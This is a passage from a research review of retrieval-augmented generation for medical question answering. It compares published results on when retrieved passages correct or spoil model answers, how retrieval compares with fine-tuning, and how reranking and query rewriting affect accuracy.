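The two Llama models also had to name diagnoses, without answer options, for 2,019 dermatology consultation records that aren't public. Retrieval again helped the weaker model more. Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis was right in about 44% of cases without retrieval, and retrieval raised that share by 8.2 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at about 59% and hardly changed.

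### Smaller models can also lose more

The results of Nourbakhsh and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the weakest of their five models lost the most. The table extends their multiple-choice comparison to all four collections.

| Model | No retrieval | Range across collections | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% | −3.1 |
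| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% | −1.6 |

Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 1–2 points of its baseline, but Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with medical textbooks, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe both of these models, the two largest, as staying within 1–2 points. Most of both losses came from MedQA, where Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with the textbooks. Textbooks seem unlikely to be so much worse than Yahoo Answers for medical exam questions, so something other than the quality of the evidence may be involved.

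Both sets of results can be right, because a stronger model differs in two ways. It has more right answers to lose, but it may also be better at ignoring bad passages, which lowers s. If retrieval corrected 20% of wrong answers for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, it must have spoiled about 13% of Mistral's right answers and only 5% of Llama's. Three invented models show what can happen when both things change at once:

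| Model | Right without retrieval | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 15% | 20% | −2.5 |
| Medium | 70% | 25% | 6% | +3.3 |
| Strong | 90% | 25% | 4% | −1.1 |

The weak model loses because distractors easily mislead it, and the strong model loses because the documents add little information it lacks. Comparing only the weak and middle models would suggest that retrieval favors stronger models, while comparing only the middle and strong models would suggest the opposite.

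The two studies also measured very different baselines for the same model on MedMCQA. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.8% alone and gained 9.2 points with retrieval. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that it scored 80.8% alone and lost 4.9 to 7.1 points with retrieval, depending on the collection. This change of sign fits the formula. But the 28-point difference between baselines is larger than any effect of retrieval in either study. Different samples of questions are unlikely to explain it, so the cause is probably a difference in prompts or scoring.

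A model's baseline alone doesn't predict whether retrieval will help, even within one study. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' small PubMedQA test, all five models had similar baselines, but the search results helped Llama-3.1-70B a great deal and didn't help either Qwen model.

### One strong model, two collections

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, has both gained and lost accuracy with retrieval, even though its accuracy without retrieval was similar in each case. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 MedQA questions, with seven chunks retrieved from a collection of 18 medical textbooks. The model scored 89.5% without retrieval, and retrieval reduced its accuracy by 4.36%. A much smaller version with 8 billion parameters scored 55.0% without retrieval and didn't benefit significantly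 from it either, although it had far more wrong answers to correct.

Part of the loss might come from the answer format. The models had to reply with a single letter, and He and colleagues counted any response without one clear final choice as wrong.

The other test used 449 cardiology questions from a paid question bank, which are less likely to have been in the models' training data. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on them, with a collection of 123 guidelines and textbook documents to retrieve from. Retrieval raised every model's score, and nine of the gains were statistically significant.

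| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | +32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | +23.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | +1.2 |

The gains shrink as the baseline rises, and those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 aren't significant. But Llama-3.1-8B's gain is misleading, because without passages the model tended to answer "A" whatever the question, and with retrieval it stopped. Much of its improvement may therefore come from no longer defaulting to "A".

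Two features may explain why no model lost accuracy here. The collection was specific to the field, and the models rewrote the search queries themselves, which may have found better evidence than searching with the original question. Tarabanis and colleagues didn't test these features separately.

### Guidelines for midwives and for HIV care

In a system for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, better retrieval found more relevant passages but did not improve the answers. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant that runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents and gives the top three to Gemma 4 E4B, a small model. Ren tested it on 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya. A language model graded the answers by the share of expected key facts they contained, with half credit for partial mentions.

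| Retriever | Relevant passages among the top three | Key facts, original prompt | Key facts, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| Older | 27.0% | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| Newer | 39.6% | 12.6% | 27.9% |

The newer retriever raised precision by 12.6 points, but the answers contained almost the same share of key facts. The model did best with no passages. With the original prompt, the model often told the nurse to refer the patient to a doctor instead of giving advice. The revised prompt nearly eliminated these responses but didn't change the ranking.

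Retrieval lowered the scores of larger models more. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, the loss grew from 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The latter loss is large, since models of about that size score only 0.26 or 0.27 without retrieval. This trend matches the pattern Kim and colleagues reported, but not the one Nourbakhsh and colleagues reported.

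In the Kenyan cases, most passages were irrelevant even with the newer retriever, and their average relevance was 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 6. They often matched the topic but lacked the detail a nurse would need. These results don't quite support Ren's view that retrieval on the device is "essentially solved" and that the main problem is how the small model uses the passages.

The wording of a question can change which passages the search finds, and with them the answer. Two questions described the same pregnant patient, the first with "severe nausea" and the second with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The first search found a passage on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. The second found a definition and a study exercise for students, and the answer recommended only "an antiemetic", a drug against nausea.

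If a system could predict which questions retrieval would help, it could search only for those. In a test with 300 questions and a related model, choosing perfectly when to search would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%. But the retriever's similarity scores were no better than chance at separating the questions that retrieval helped from those it hurt.

Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, examined whether question difficulty matters. They wrote or adapted 63 open-ended questions, from basic facts to complex patient cases, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B excerpts from major HIV guidelines. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5 on comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. Overall, the excerpts slightly lowered both models' scores.

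The researchers then excluded questions for which a model had responded that the excerpts lacked the answer. On the rest, Llama-3.1-8B did better with retrieval on the exam questions and complex cases but worse on the basic questions. MedGemma-27B did better with retrieval on the exam questions but worse on the basic questions and complex cases.

When asked which cells HIV mainly infects, one model discussed the guideline excerpts instead of answering. Most models can answer this question without retrieval, so retrieval could do little to improve the answer but could still make it worse.

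This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers started with only 11 basic questions, 10 exam questions and 21 complex cases, then removed some based on the models' output after retrieval. The remaining questions may be ones where the models used the excerpts better. MedGemma-27B also did worse with retrieval on complex cases, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether retrieval helps.

### How well frontier models read

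Most of these studies report only the net change. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring c and s directly in *IRB*. They generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia articles and the sources those articles cite, and compared each model's answers with and without the top five retrieved documents. The table shows the rates derived from their results for questions without a false premise. "Found" means that all the source documents were among the five, and "missed" that at least one wasn't.

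| Model | Right answers spoiled, sources found | Right answers spoiled, sources missed | Wrong answers corrected, sources found | Wrong answers corrected, sources missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.1% | 12.1% | 84.4% | 53.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.6% | 31.1% | 87.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | 31.8% | 82.7% | 41.9% |

Do and colleagues conclude that frontier models are already "highly reliable readers" and that developers should concentrate on the retriever. All four models tested with the sources in the prompt corrected more than 80% of their wrong answers and changed few right answers to wrong ones. When the search missed a source, the four reasoning models changed 10–18% of their right answers to wrong ones, compared with 22–32% for the other four. This supports the idea that models get better at ignoring unhelpful text as they improve,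 though this ability may depend more on reasoning than on size.

The correction rate in the last column seems too high. A model shouldn't correct half of its wrong answers without the evidence, so other documents probably contained the answers too, as Do and colleagues suggest. This is probably rarer in medicine, where a search often finds nothing relevant.

Retrieval can lower even a reliable reader's accuracy if the model already answers most questions correctly. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time without retrieval, and the search finds the sources for half of its questions. At GPT-5's rates, retrieval would turn 7.6% of its right answers wrong, lowering accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. To break even, retrieval would have to correct 68% of its wrong answers. GPT-5.4's losses on medical questions are therefore compatible with a finding that frontier models read retrieved documents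 well.

With more retrieved documents, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini refused fewer questions, so the numbers of correct and incorrect answers both rose. In a medical system, the extra incorrect answers could be worse than refusals.

### Knowledge that training cannot supply

Retrieval should help even the strongest models when the answer was not in their training data. If a doctor asks for a patient's last potassium result, a model without the record has an accuracy close to zero. Retrieval can therefore spoil almost no right answers, and the gain depends on finding the right entry. However, a model that would have admitted it didn't know may now report a value from the wrong date. Questions about a hospital's unpublished protocols are similar.

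Do and colleagues' results show how large the gain from retrieval can be for recent facts. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024. On questions with sources from 2025, it scored 30.4% alone and 83.5% with retrieval. On questions with sources from 2024, it scored 48.4% alone and 81.4% with retrieval. Retrieval almost eliminated the disadvantage of not having seen newer material. However, these are general questions, and some of the 2025 documents must report older facts, because GPT-5 could hardly have answered nearly a third of the questions alone otherwise.

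The medical evidence is less direct. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. But their own question sets rarely require recent or local information, so their finding that retrieval doesn't help GPT-5.4 shouldn't be applied to questions about new drugs or hospital protocols.

The BMJ Best Practice test suggests that current models can still benefit from specific guidance. The relevant excerpt must have corrected more than three quarters of the plans in which Gemini 3.8 Flash would otherwise have departed from the guidance. The right text had already been selected, so this result shows what is possible rather than what a search achieves.

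A model is harder to correct on a changed guideline than on a new drug, because it may already have a confident answer that used to be right. A model that resists bad web pages by relying on its training might also keep recommending graded exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome, even when its prompt includes the current British guideline, which advises against it.

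## Why retrieval does not close the gap to a fine-tuned model

On free-text MedQA, retrieval brought GPT-4o only slightly closer to the score it reached after fine-tuning on similar questions. For MedBioLM, Kim compared GPT-4o with a version fine-tuned on 10,178 MedQA questions and answers, testing each with and without retrieval. Besides ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, the table includes BLEURT, a neural network's rating of how well an answer matches the reference. BERTScore and BLEURT can be negative.

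| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | −20.45 | −141.61 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 6.86 | −20.71 | −70.49 |
| Fine-tuned | 43.17 | 39.16 | 33.43 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 40.51 | 33.43 | 8.63 |

A simple ratio expresses how far retrieval gets:

share of gap closed = (base model with retrieval − base model) ÷ (fine-tuned model − base model)

Retrieval closed about 6% of the gap in ROUGE-1 (2.51 ÷ 38.82). If the score of 11.33 with one retrieved item also belongs to GPT-4o, retrieving one item closed 18%. The share varies even more with the choice of measure. For the same answers, retrieval closed 41% of the gap in BLEURT and none in BERTScore.

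### What training teaches and what passages supply

A fine-tuned model may be ahead because it has more medical knowledge, but training on question-answer pairs also teaches it what kind of answer is expected. In the case of the man with ALS, a textbook passage can supply the name SOD1, but it doesn't show the model that the expected answer is "mutation in SOD1" rather than a sentence about his likely disease.

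| What a good score requires | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| The right length and style | Thousands of examples show it | Textbook prose doesn't show it |
| The task's conventions, such as naming a mutation and not a disease | The reference answers show many of them | Passages rarely show them |
| Medical facts | The model can learn those that the training answers contain | Passages can supply any fact in the collection, including new ones |
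| Skill in using evidence | The model can learn it if the training prompts include passages | Passages supply the evidence but not the skill |

Kim's multiple-choice results suggest that missing medical knowledge explains little of the 39-point gap. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the multiple-choice MedQA questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned on the same number of training questions answered 88.0%. If fine-tuning had added many medical facts, it should have raised this score by more than one point, since GPT-4o had missed 13% of the questions.

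The comparison is imperfect. Recognising the right answer among four options is easier than producing it, so GPT-4o would probably get fewer questions right without the options. Kim also fine-tuned separate models for the two formats, and the free-text model may have learned things that the multiple-choice model did not.

Answer length alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose the ROUGE-1 scores are F1, every reference has three words, and GPT-4o's replies have 40 words. A reply containing the whole reference would score 14, so if all other replies scored zero, an average of 4.35 would mean that about 31% of replies contained the reference. Cutting those replies down to the three correct words would raise the average to 31 and close 69% of the gap without any medical training. This rough estimate is probably too high, because wrong replies also score a few points for words like "of".

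MedBioLM's index complicates the explanation because it consists of question-answer pairs, which could have shown GPT-4o what a short answer looks like. Kim doesn't specify which answers the index held. If they were brief exam answers, GPT-4o should have picked up the format, and its score should have risen by more than 2.5 points. If they were long explanations, they would have encouraged the wrong format.

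Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee the right format either. In *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1*, Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi (2025) entered MedHopQA, a competition with short-answer questions about diseases, genes and chemicals, using Llama 3 8B trained on 10,000 biomedical question-answer pairs from other datasets. They trained one version on short answers, one on long answers and one on both.

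On the validation questions, all three versions had exact match scores of about 0.5. On the official test, the combined version scored 0.2 and the other two scored 0.0. Much of the drop came from differences in wording. For example, the models wrote "2", "Chr.2" or "Chromosome 2p13" where the reference was "Chromosome 2". After the team refined the prompt and added light post-processing, the exact match score was 0.49 on an unofficial test.

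In this case, the fine-tuned model's advantage included some knowledge as well as format. Even on a second official measure, which gave credit for any answer that meant the same as the reference answer, the best version scored only 0.31. The untrained models had exact match scores near zero, mainly because their answers were wrong or irrelevant.

A retrieval system did far better in the same competition. *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX -- MedHopQA* (2026) reports an exact match score of 0.840 and a score for meaning of 0.863. The system retrieved text from Wikipedia, the source of the competition's questions, and then used Wikipedia to convert its short answers to standard names. This conversion raised exact match without training the language model. The two teams' systems differed throughout, so their scores don't isolate the effect of retrieval, but they show that a short-answer task doesn't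 always favour fine-tuning.

### Retrieval closes more of the gap on multiple-choice questions

Kim's later MedBioRAG paper (December 2025) is much more favourable to retrieval. Its models only had to choose an answer, so the base model lost few points for writing too much. The scores below are accuracy in percent.

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with retrieval | Share of gap closed |
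|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, multiple choice | 81.82 | 86.86 | 87.88 | 89.47 | 83% |
| PubMedQA | 44.74 | 66.67 | 80.70 | 85.00 | 61% |

The contrast with 6% fits the idea that most of the free-text gap came from format. But the search method also changed between the two papers, from keyword search in MedBioLM to mainly embedding search in MedBioRAG. In Kim's tests on two other collections, embedding search raised NDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, from 31.34 to 37.91 on one and from 48.35 to 61.02 on the other. Better evidence could therefore explain some of the improvement.

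GPT-4o's baseline score on multiple-choice MedQA also changed, from 87.0% in the first paper to 81.82% in the second, while the fine-tuned model stayed at about 88%. With retrieval, GPT-4o scored 86.86%, slightly below the earlier baseline, so measured against that baseline, retrieval would have closed none of the gap. Kim doesn't explain why the baselines differ.

The paper also doesn't give the number of test questions, but most of the MedQA scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 99. If that was the total, GPT-4o got 81 questions right alone and 86 with retrieval, and the fine-tuned model got 87. The 83% then means that retrieval gained five of the six questions separating the two models, and a single different answer would have changed it to 67% or 100%. Most of the PubMedQA scores fit a test of 114 questions, where retrieval gained 25 of the 41 questions separating the models,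 so that result depends less on any single answer. The fine-tuned model's scores with retrieval, 89.47 on MedQA and 85.00 on PubMedQA, don't fit the totals for their question sets, so those runs may have used different numbers of questions.

On PubMedQA, passages may have helped partly by making models answer "yes" or "no" instead of "maybe". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models that had answered "maybe" most often in the MedBioLM tests, each gained about 20 points with retrieval. GPT-4o-mini, which had answered "maybe" least often, fell from 77.55% to 76.32%. Counts of each label with retrieval would have settled the question, but Kim doesn't report them.

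Retrieval had mixed results on long answers. On BioASQ's long-answer questions, it raised GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 score from 13.97 to 22.29, closing 44% of the gap to the fine-tuned model. On PubMedQA's long answers, it closed only 7% of the gap. On LiveQA, a set of questions from the public, there was no gap to close, because the fine-tuned model scored lower than GPT-4o did without task-specific training.

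### When passages make a fine-tuned model worse

Retrieval lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 score on free-text MedQA by 2.7 points and its BLEURT score by 24.8. Kim describes the versions with and without retrieval as not substantially different, but this is reasonable only for ROUGE and BLEU, which both measure word overlap. Kim's discussion also appears to mix up two rows of results, combining the ROUGE-1 score of the version without retrieval with the BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT scores of the version with retrieval as if they belonged to the same model.

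The results may also contain a copying error, because 33.43 is listed both as the BLEURT score without retrieval and as the BERTScore with retrieval. If the BLEURT score is wrong, the size of the BLEURT drop is unknown. The drop in BERTScore from 39.16 would still hold unless the BERTScore is the error.

A mismatch between training and testing could explain the loss. During fine-tuning, Kim's model learned to write the answer directly after the question. With retrieval, the prompt also contains other questions and answers, and the model wasn't trained on when to use them or ignore them. The model also learned to write short exam answers, so it may copy a retrieved answer in that style. Kim doesn't publish the outputs, so readers can't check whether this happened.

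A strong model can also lose accuracy because it has more right answers that retrieved passages can turn wrong. The LiveQA results in Kim's later paper are harder to explain that way. Retrieval lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 score from 24.12 to 15.73, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 26.96 to 27.33. The fine-tuned model started with the lower score, yet only its score fell, as one would expect if its training had made it worse at handling passages.

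But on three other sets of long-answer questions, retrieval raised the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 score by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and it also helped on all the multiple-choice and yes/no sets. It's unclear whether these models were trained with passages. The formula in MedBioRAG includes retrieved text in the training input, but Kim lists the same training runs as in MedBioLM, with durations that match to the second, so they were probably the same models, trained without passages.

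Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, fine-tuned two open models on about 15,000 questions, each paired with its retrieved passages and the correct answer. They then tested the models with and without the top five passages.

| Model and question set | Untrained, no retrieval | Fine-tuned, no retrieval | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
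| Llama 2 13B, PubMedQA | 55.4% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, MedMCQA | 47.2% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| Falcon 40B, PubMedQA | 52.1% | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Falcon 40B, MedMCQA | 44.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Retrieval added 7.5 to 8.2 points in every case. Two medical professionals checked 100 sampled answers and found factual errors in 14% with retrieval and 35% without. These results support matching the training prompts to the prompts used later.

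These results may overstate the benefit of retrieval, though. The models had learned to answer with passages, so taking the passages away could have lowered their scores partly because the test no longer matched their training. To separate this effect from the benefit of the passages, Hassan and colleagues would have needed a model trained on the same questions without passages. They also didn't test the untrained models with retrieval, so we can't calculate how much of the gap passages alone would close.

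Models with general medical training can also have trouble using retrieved passages, even without training on a specific exam. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four such models on radiology questions. They averaged 67% both without retrieval and with ordinary retrieval. A system that searched and reasoned in several steps raised the average to 75%, so the models could still benefit from evidence after medical training.

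### Tests that control the answer format

If format explains most of MedBioLM's gap, a test that makes both models answer in the same form should show a much smaller gap. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares Gemma 3 4B with its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. Both models had to return a single letter in a fixed data format, and fewer than 0.5% of outputs broke the format in any condition.

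Each model answered with and without up to three passages from the explanations that accompany MedMCQA's training questions. Buskila reports how many answers changed in each direction:

| Model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 591 (46.4%) | 602 (47.3%) | 156 | 145 |
| MedGemma 4B | 678 (53.3%) | 654 (51.4%) | 124 | 148 |

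The gap between the two models is 6.8 points, far smaller than in MedBioLM's free-text results, although the measures differ. Retrieval closed 13% of the gap, or 11 of its 87 questions. Neither effect of retrieval was statistically significant, but the advantage of medical training was.

The net change was tiny because the passages corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. They changed whether the answer was right on 301 questions for Gemma and 272 for MedGemma. They corrected 23% of Gemma's wrong answers and made 25% of its right ones wrong, compared with 21% and 22% for MedGemma. Chance variation between runs can't explain these changes, because repeated runs of the same setup agreed more than 99% of the time.

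Format can't explain MedGemma's lead, so training must have improved the model's medical knowledge, its reasoning about cases, or both. GPT-4o gained only one point from training in the multiple-choice version, but a model with 4 billion parameters has much more medicine left to learn.

Buskila suggests several reasons why retrieval didn't help as much as fine-tuning. Exam cases require the model to combine findings, and even a relevant passage may not help with that. A small model may also struggle to read three passages while solving the case. The MedMCQA explanations are broad but not authoritative, and MedGemma may already know much of what they contain. The experiment doesn't test these reasons separately, and a better collection might have changed the result.

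Retrieval did much better on facts the models couldn't have known. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024 and tested three models whose training data ended before then. Besides retrieval, they tried two kinds of fine-tuning. One continued the models' training on the text of the event articles, and the other trained them on questions with answers.

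| Model | Base | Trained on articles | With retrieval | Trained on questions | Share closed by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% | 77% |

Training on the articles closed only 8% to 12% of the gap, although the articles contained the relevant facts. It seems that training once more on text about an event doesn't reliably let a model answer questions about it. With retrieval, the text is in the prompt when the model answers.

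The high scores after training on questions are harder to interpret. Language models wrote all the questions, one model for the training set and another for the test set, both using the same event descriptions. The training questions could have contained facts needed to answer the test questions. The models trained on them might also have learned to spot the kind of option that a language model tends to make correct. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can mix up knowledge with answer patterns and shortcuts.

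The retrieval prompts also helped with format, because they included three worked examples. Yang and colleagues don't mention any examples in the base models' prompts. Part of the apparent effect of retrieval may come from the worked examples, especially as the base models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### When retrieval beats fine-tuning

*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes widespread agreement that retrieval is the better way to give a model new knowledge, particularly obscure or specialised facts. This seems to contradict MedBioLM. An early source of the view is a 2023 study by Ovadia and colleagues. It found that retrieval consistently beat unsupervised fine-tuning on subjects including anatomy and biology, according to *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026).

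Much of the contradiction comes from differences in fine-tuning. Ovadia and colleagues used unsupervised fine-tuning, which continues training on plain text, as Yang and colleagues did with the event articles. This may teach facts, though apparently not efficiently, and it gives the model no practice with the test's answer format. Kim trained on questions and answers from the same exam as the test. Retrieval can therefore outperform the first kind of fine-tuning but not the second, even if it works equally well in both comparisons.

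Retrieval has also beaten training on questions and answers. Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Medical LLMs*, compared both methods and their combination on MedQuAD, a set of 47,457 medical questions with long answers from trusted health websites. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Fine-tuned | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
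| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.7 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 | 38.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.3 | 35.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 30.6 | 30.2 |

Retrieval beat fine-tuning for all five models, significantly for the first three. Llama-3.1-8B improved on all 14 of the study's measures. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned models didn't consistently beat retrieval alone, and for Mistral-7B the combination scored clearly lower on this measure.

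The setup favoured retrieval, however. Pingua and colleagues filled the searchable store with the training dataset and don't make clear whether they excluded the 75 test questions. If the store held the same or nearly the same questions, the model could copy the reference answer from the retrieved text, which would raise any score based on shared words. With exam questions, a search rarely finds anything so close to the answer.

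The test of fine-tuning was also weak. The researchers trained the models on the data only once, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse at predicting the text of medical answers. Without scores for the models before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether it helped.

Wording matters less and retrieval can have a large effect when the needed information is in a guideline and human experts mark the answers. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested GPT-4o-mini on 85 questions about German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist judged 20.0% of its answers correct without retrieval and 57.6% with it. The study didn't include a fine-tuned model, but a gain this large would be hard to explain by format.

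Medically trained models also struggle with rare cases. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests questions that ordinary guidelines don't cover, and MedGemma answered only 37.1% of them correctly without retrieval. GPT-5.2, a general model, did better with five retrieved case reports than specialised medical models did with the one correct report. But GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, so this isn't a fair comparison of retrieval and training.

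Medical training may add little when the answer is already in a patient's record. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found no measurable difference on open-ended questions between HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, a medical reasoning model, and a general Qwen model of the same size. With retrieval from long records, however, the medical model had the best results on several measures, another case in which training and retrieval worked well together.

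### The missing control

The simplest way to find out what fine-tuning taught MedBioLM would be to show the base model the answer format. Kim's prompt requested only concise and accurate answers, with no examples, so a complete sentence could reasonably count as concise. A stricter prompt would request the answer alone, in no more than five words, and include a few training questions with their reference answers. No published study seems to have done this with free-text MedQA and compared the result with a fine-tuned model.

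Such a test would split the gap into two parts:

fine-tuned − base = (base shown the format − base) + (fine-tuned − base shown the format)

Suppose GPT-4o scored 30 after seeing the format and 34 when it also had retrieved passages. The format would then explain 66% of the original gap. Retrieval would close 4 of the remaining 13.2 points, or 30%, although it added only 1.5 points more than in Kim's experiment. A share of 6% can therefore make retrieval look almost useless when most of the gap comes from not knowing the format, which passages were unlikely to supply.

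The examples should be the same for every question, because examples retrieved for their similarity to the question can supply medical facts as well as a format. A second control could fine-tune GPT-4o on short answers to non-medical questions, which would teach it to be brief but add little medical knowledge. If this model performed nearly as well as Kim's fine-tuned model, medical training would explain very little of the gap.

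*Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering over full-text biomedical research* (Tao, Satija and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design, though with a different task. Three models answered 16 fixed questions about each of 150 papers on HIV drug resistance, such as which countries the samples came from. The models received the complete paper each time, so all conditions had the same evidence. The study compared base models, base models with written rules for each question, fine-tuned models, and fine-tuned models with the rules.

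The rules came from the same 250 papers that the team used for fine-tuning, so they conveyed some of the same conventions in words. Both methods improved at least one measure for every model, and adding the rules to the fine-tuned models didn't improve them further. This suggests that the rules and the training overlapped. But fine-tuning mostly improved precision, by making the models report fewer wrong items, while the rules mostly improved recall, by making them miss fewer right ones. The rules therefore didn't simply reproduce what the models learned in training.

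Examples can also recover part of a fine-tuned model's advantage. An older comparison, *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2023), covered 12 biomedical tasks. The best average score was 0.456 without examples, 0.486 with five examples and 0.513 with fine-tuning, so five examples closed about half of the gap. The best scores in each setting may come from different models, so they don't show how much examples would help any one model.

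Examples that closely match the question can help even more than fine-tuning. For each question from MedQA and MedMCQA, *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models two relevant examples with written reasoning. The gains were larger than those from fine-tuning on such reasoning, and combining the two worked best. However, relevant examples provide useful facts and a way of reasoning as well as the format, so this result doesn't show which of them produced the gains either.

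Unequal instructions can distort such comparisons even when format isn't the issue. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* found that a fine-tuned model with retrieval gave the most accurate answers to patients' questions after surgery. All the enhanced systems were also much better than the baseline at refusing questions outside their scope. But the researchers had told only the enhanced systems when to refuse, and they acknowledge that this probably explains the baseline's lower score.

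A few examples may still fail to convey conventions that are complicated or partly arbitrary. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* compared language models given retrieved, labelled examples with a smaller model trained on thousands of labelled examples. The task was to name the relationship between two items in a text, such as a drug and a protein. On one dataset, after 20 to 35 examples, at most one answer fell outside the permitted labels, so the language models had learned the format. The examples were enough for language models to beat the trained model on that dataset and on a second, whose categories follow pharmacology. On a third, where an annotation guideline defines the categories, the trained model remained far ahead.

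MedQA's free-text answers probably lie between these cases. A few examples should show that an answer is a short phrase. They may not show whether the reference answer for a particular patient would be "mutation in SOD1", "superoxide dismutase deficiency" or "inherited motor neuron disease", and a word-overlap score penalises a medically correct answer that uses different words from the reference.

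## How filtering, prompting and training reduce the harm

Developers can reduce the harm before the passages reach the generator, inside the generator, or after it has answered. In each case, they want retrieval to make fewer right answers wrong while still correcting wrong ones. These goals often conflict. For example, a strict filter removes distractors but also discards some of the evidence.

### Reranking and better queries

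A retriever can search millions of passages quickly because it encodes them before receiving a question. A cross-encoder processes the question and one passage together, which makes it more accurate but far too slow to run on a whole collection. Many systems therefore use both. The retriever produces a long list of candidates, the cross-encoder reorders it, and only the top few passages go into the prompt.

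*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* tested this on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. The system retrieved up to 150 textbook passages and kept six, with a limit of 1,200 tokens. In some runs, the model also rewrote the patient's case as a search phrase of about ten words. A long story about a boy whose asthma gets worse in spring became "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator", which is much closer to the language of a textbook. These are results for LLaMA3-Med42-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, with one of the study's two embedding models:

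| Setup | Accuracy | Time for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 55.5% | 95 s |
| Embedding search | 59.1% | 388 s |
| Embedding search, reranked | 58.9% | 467 s |
| Embedding search with a rewritten query | 60.0% | 762 s |
| Rewritten query, reranked | 60.2% | 845 s |

Most of LLaMA3-Med42's gain came from retrieving textbook passages, and rewriting the query added about one point. Across all matched runs, reranking changed the model's accuracy by only −0.2 to +1.1 points, but it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a general model, by 1.5 to 3.0 points.

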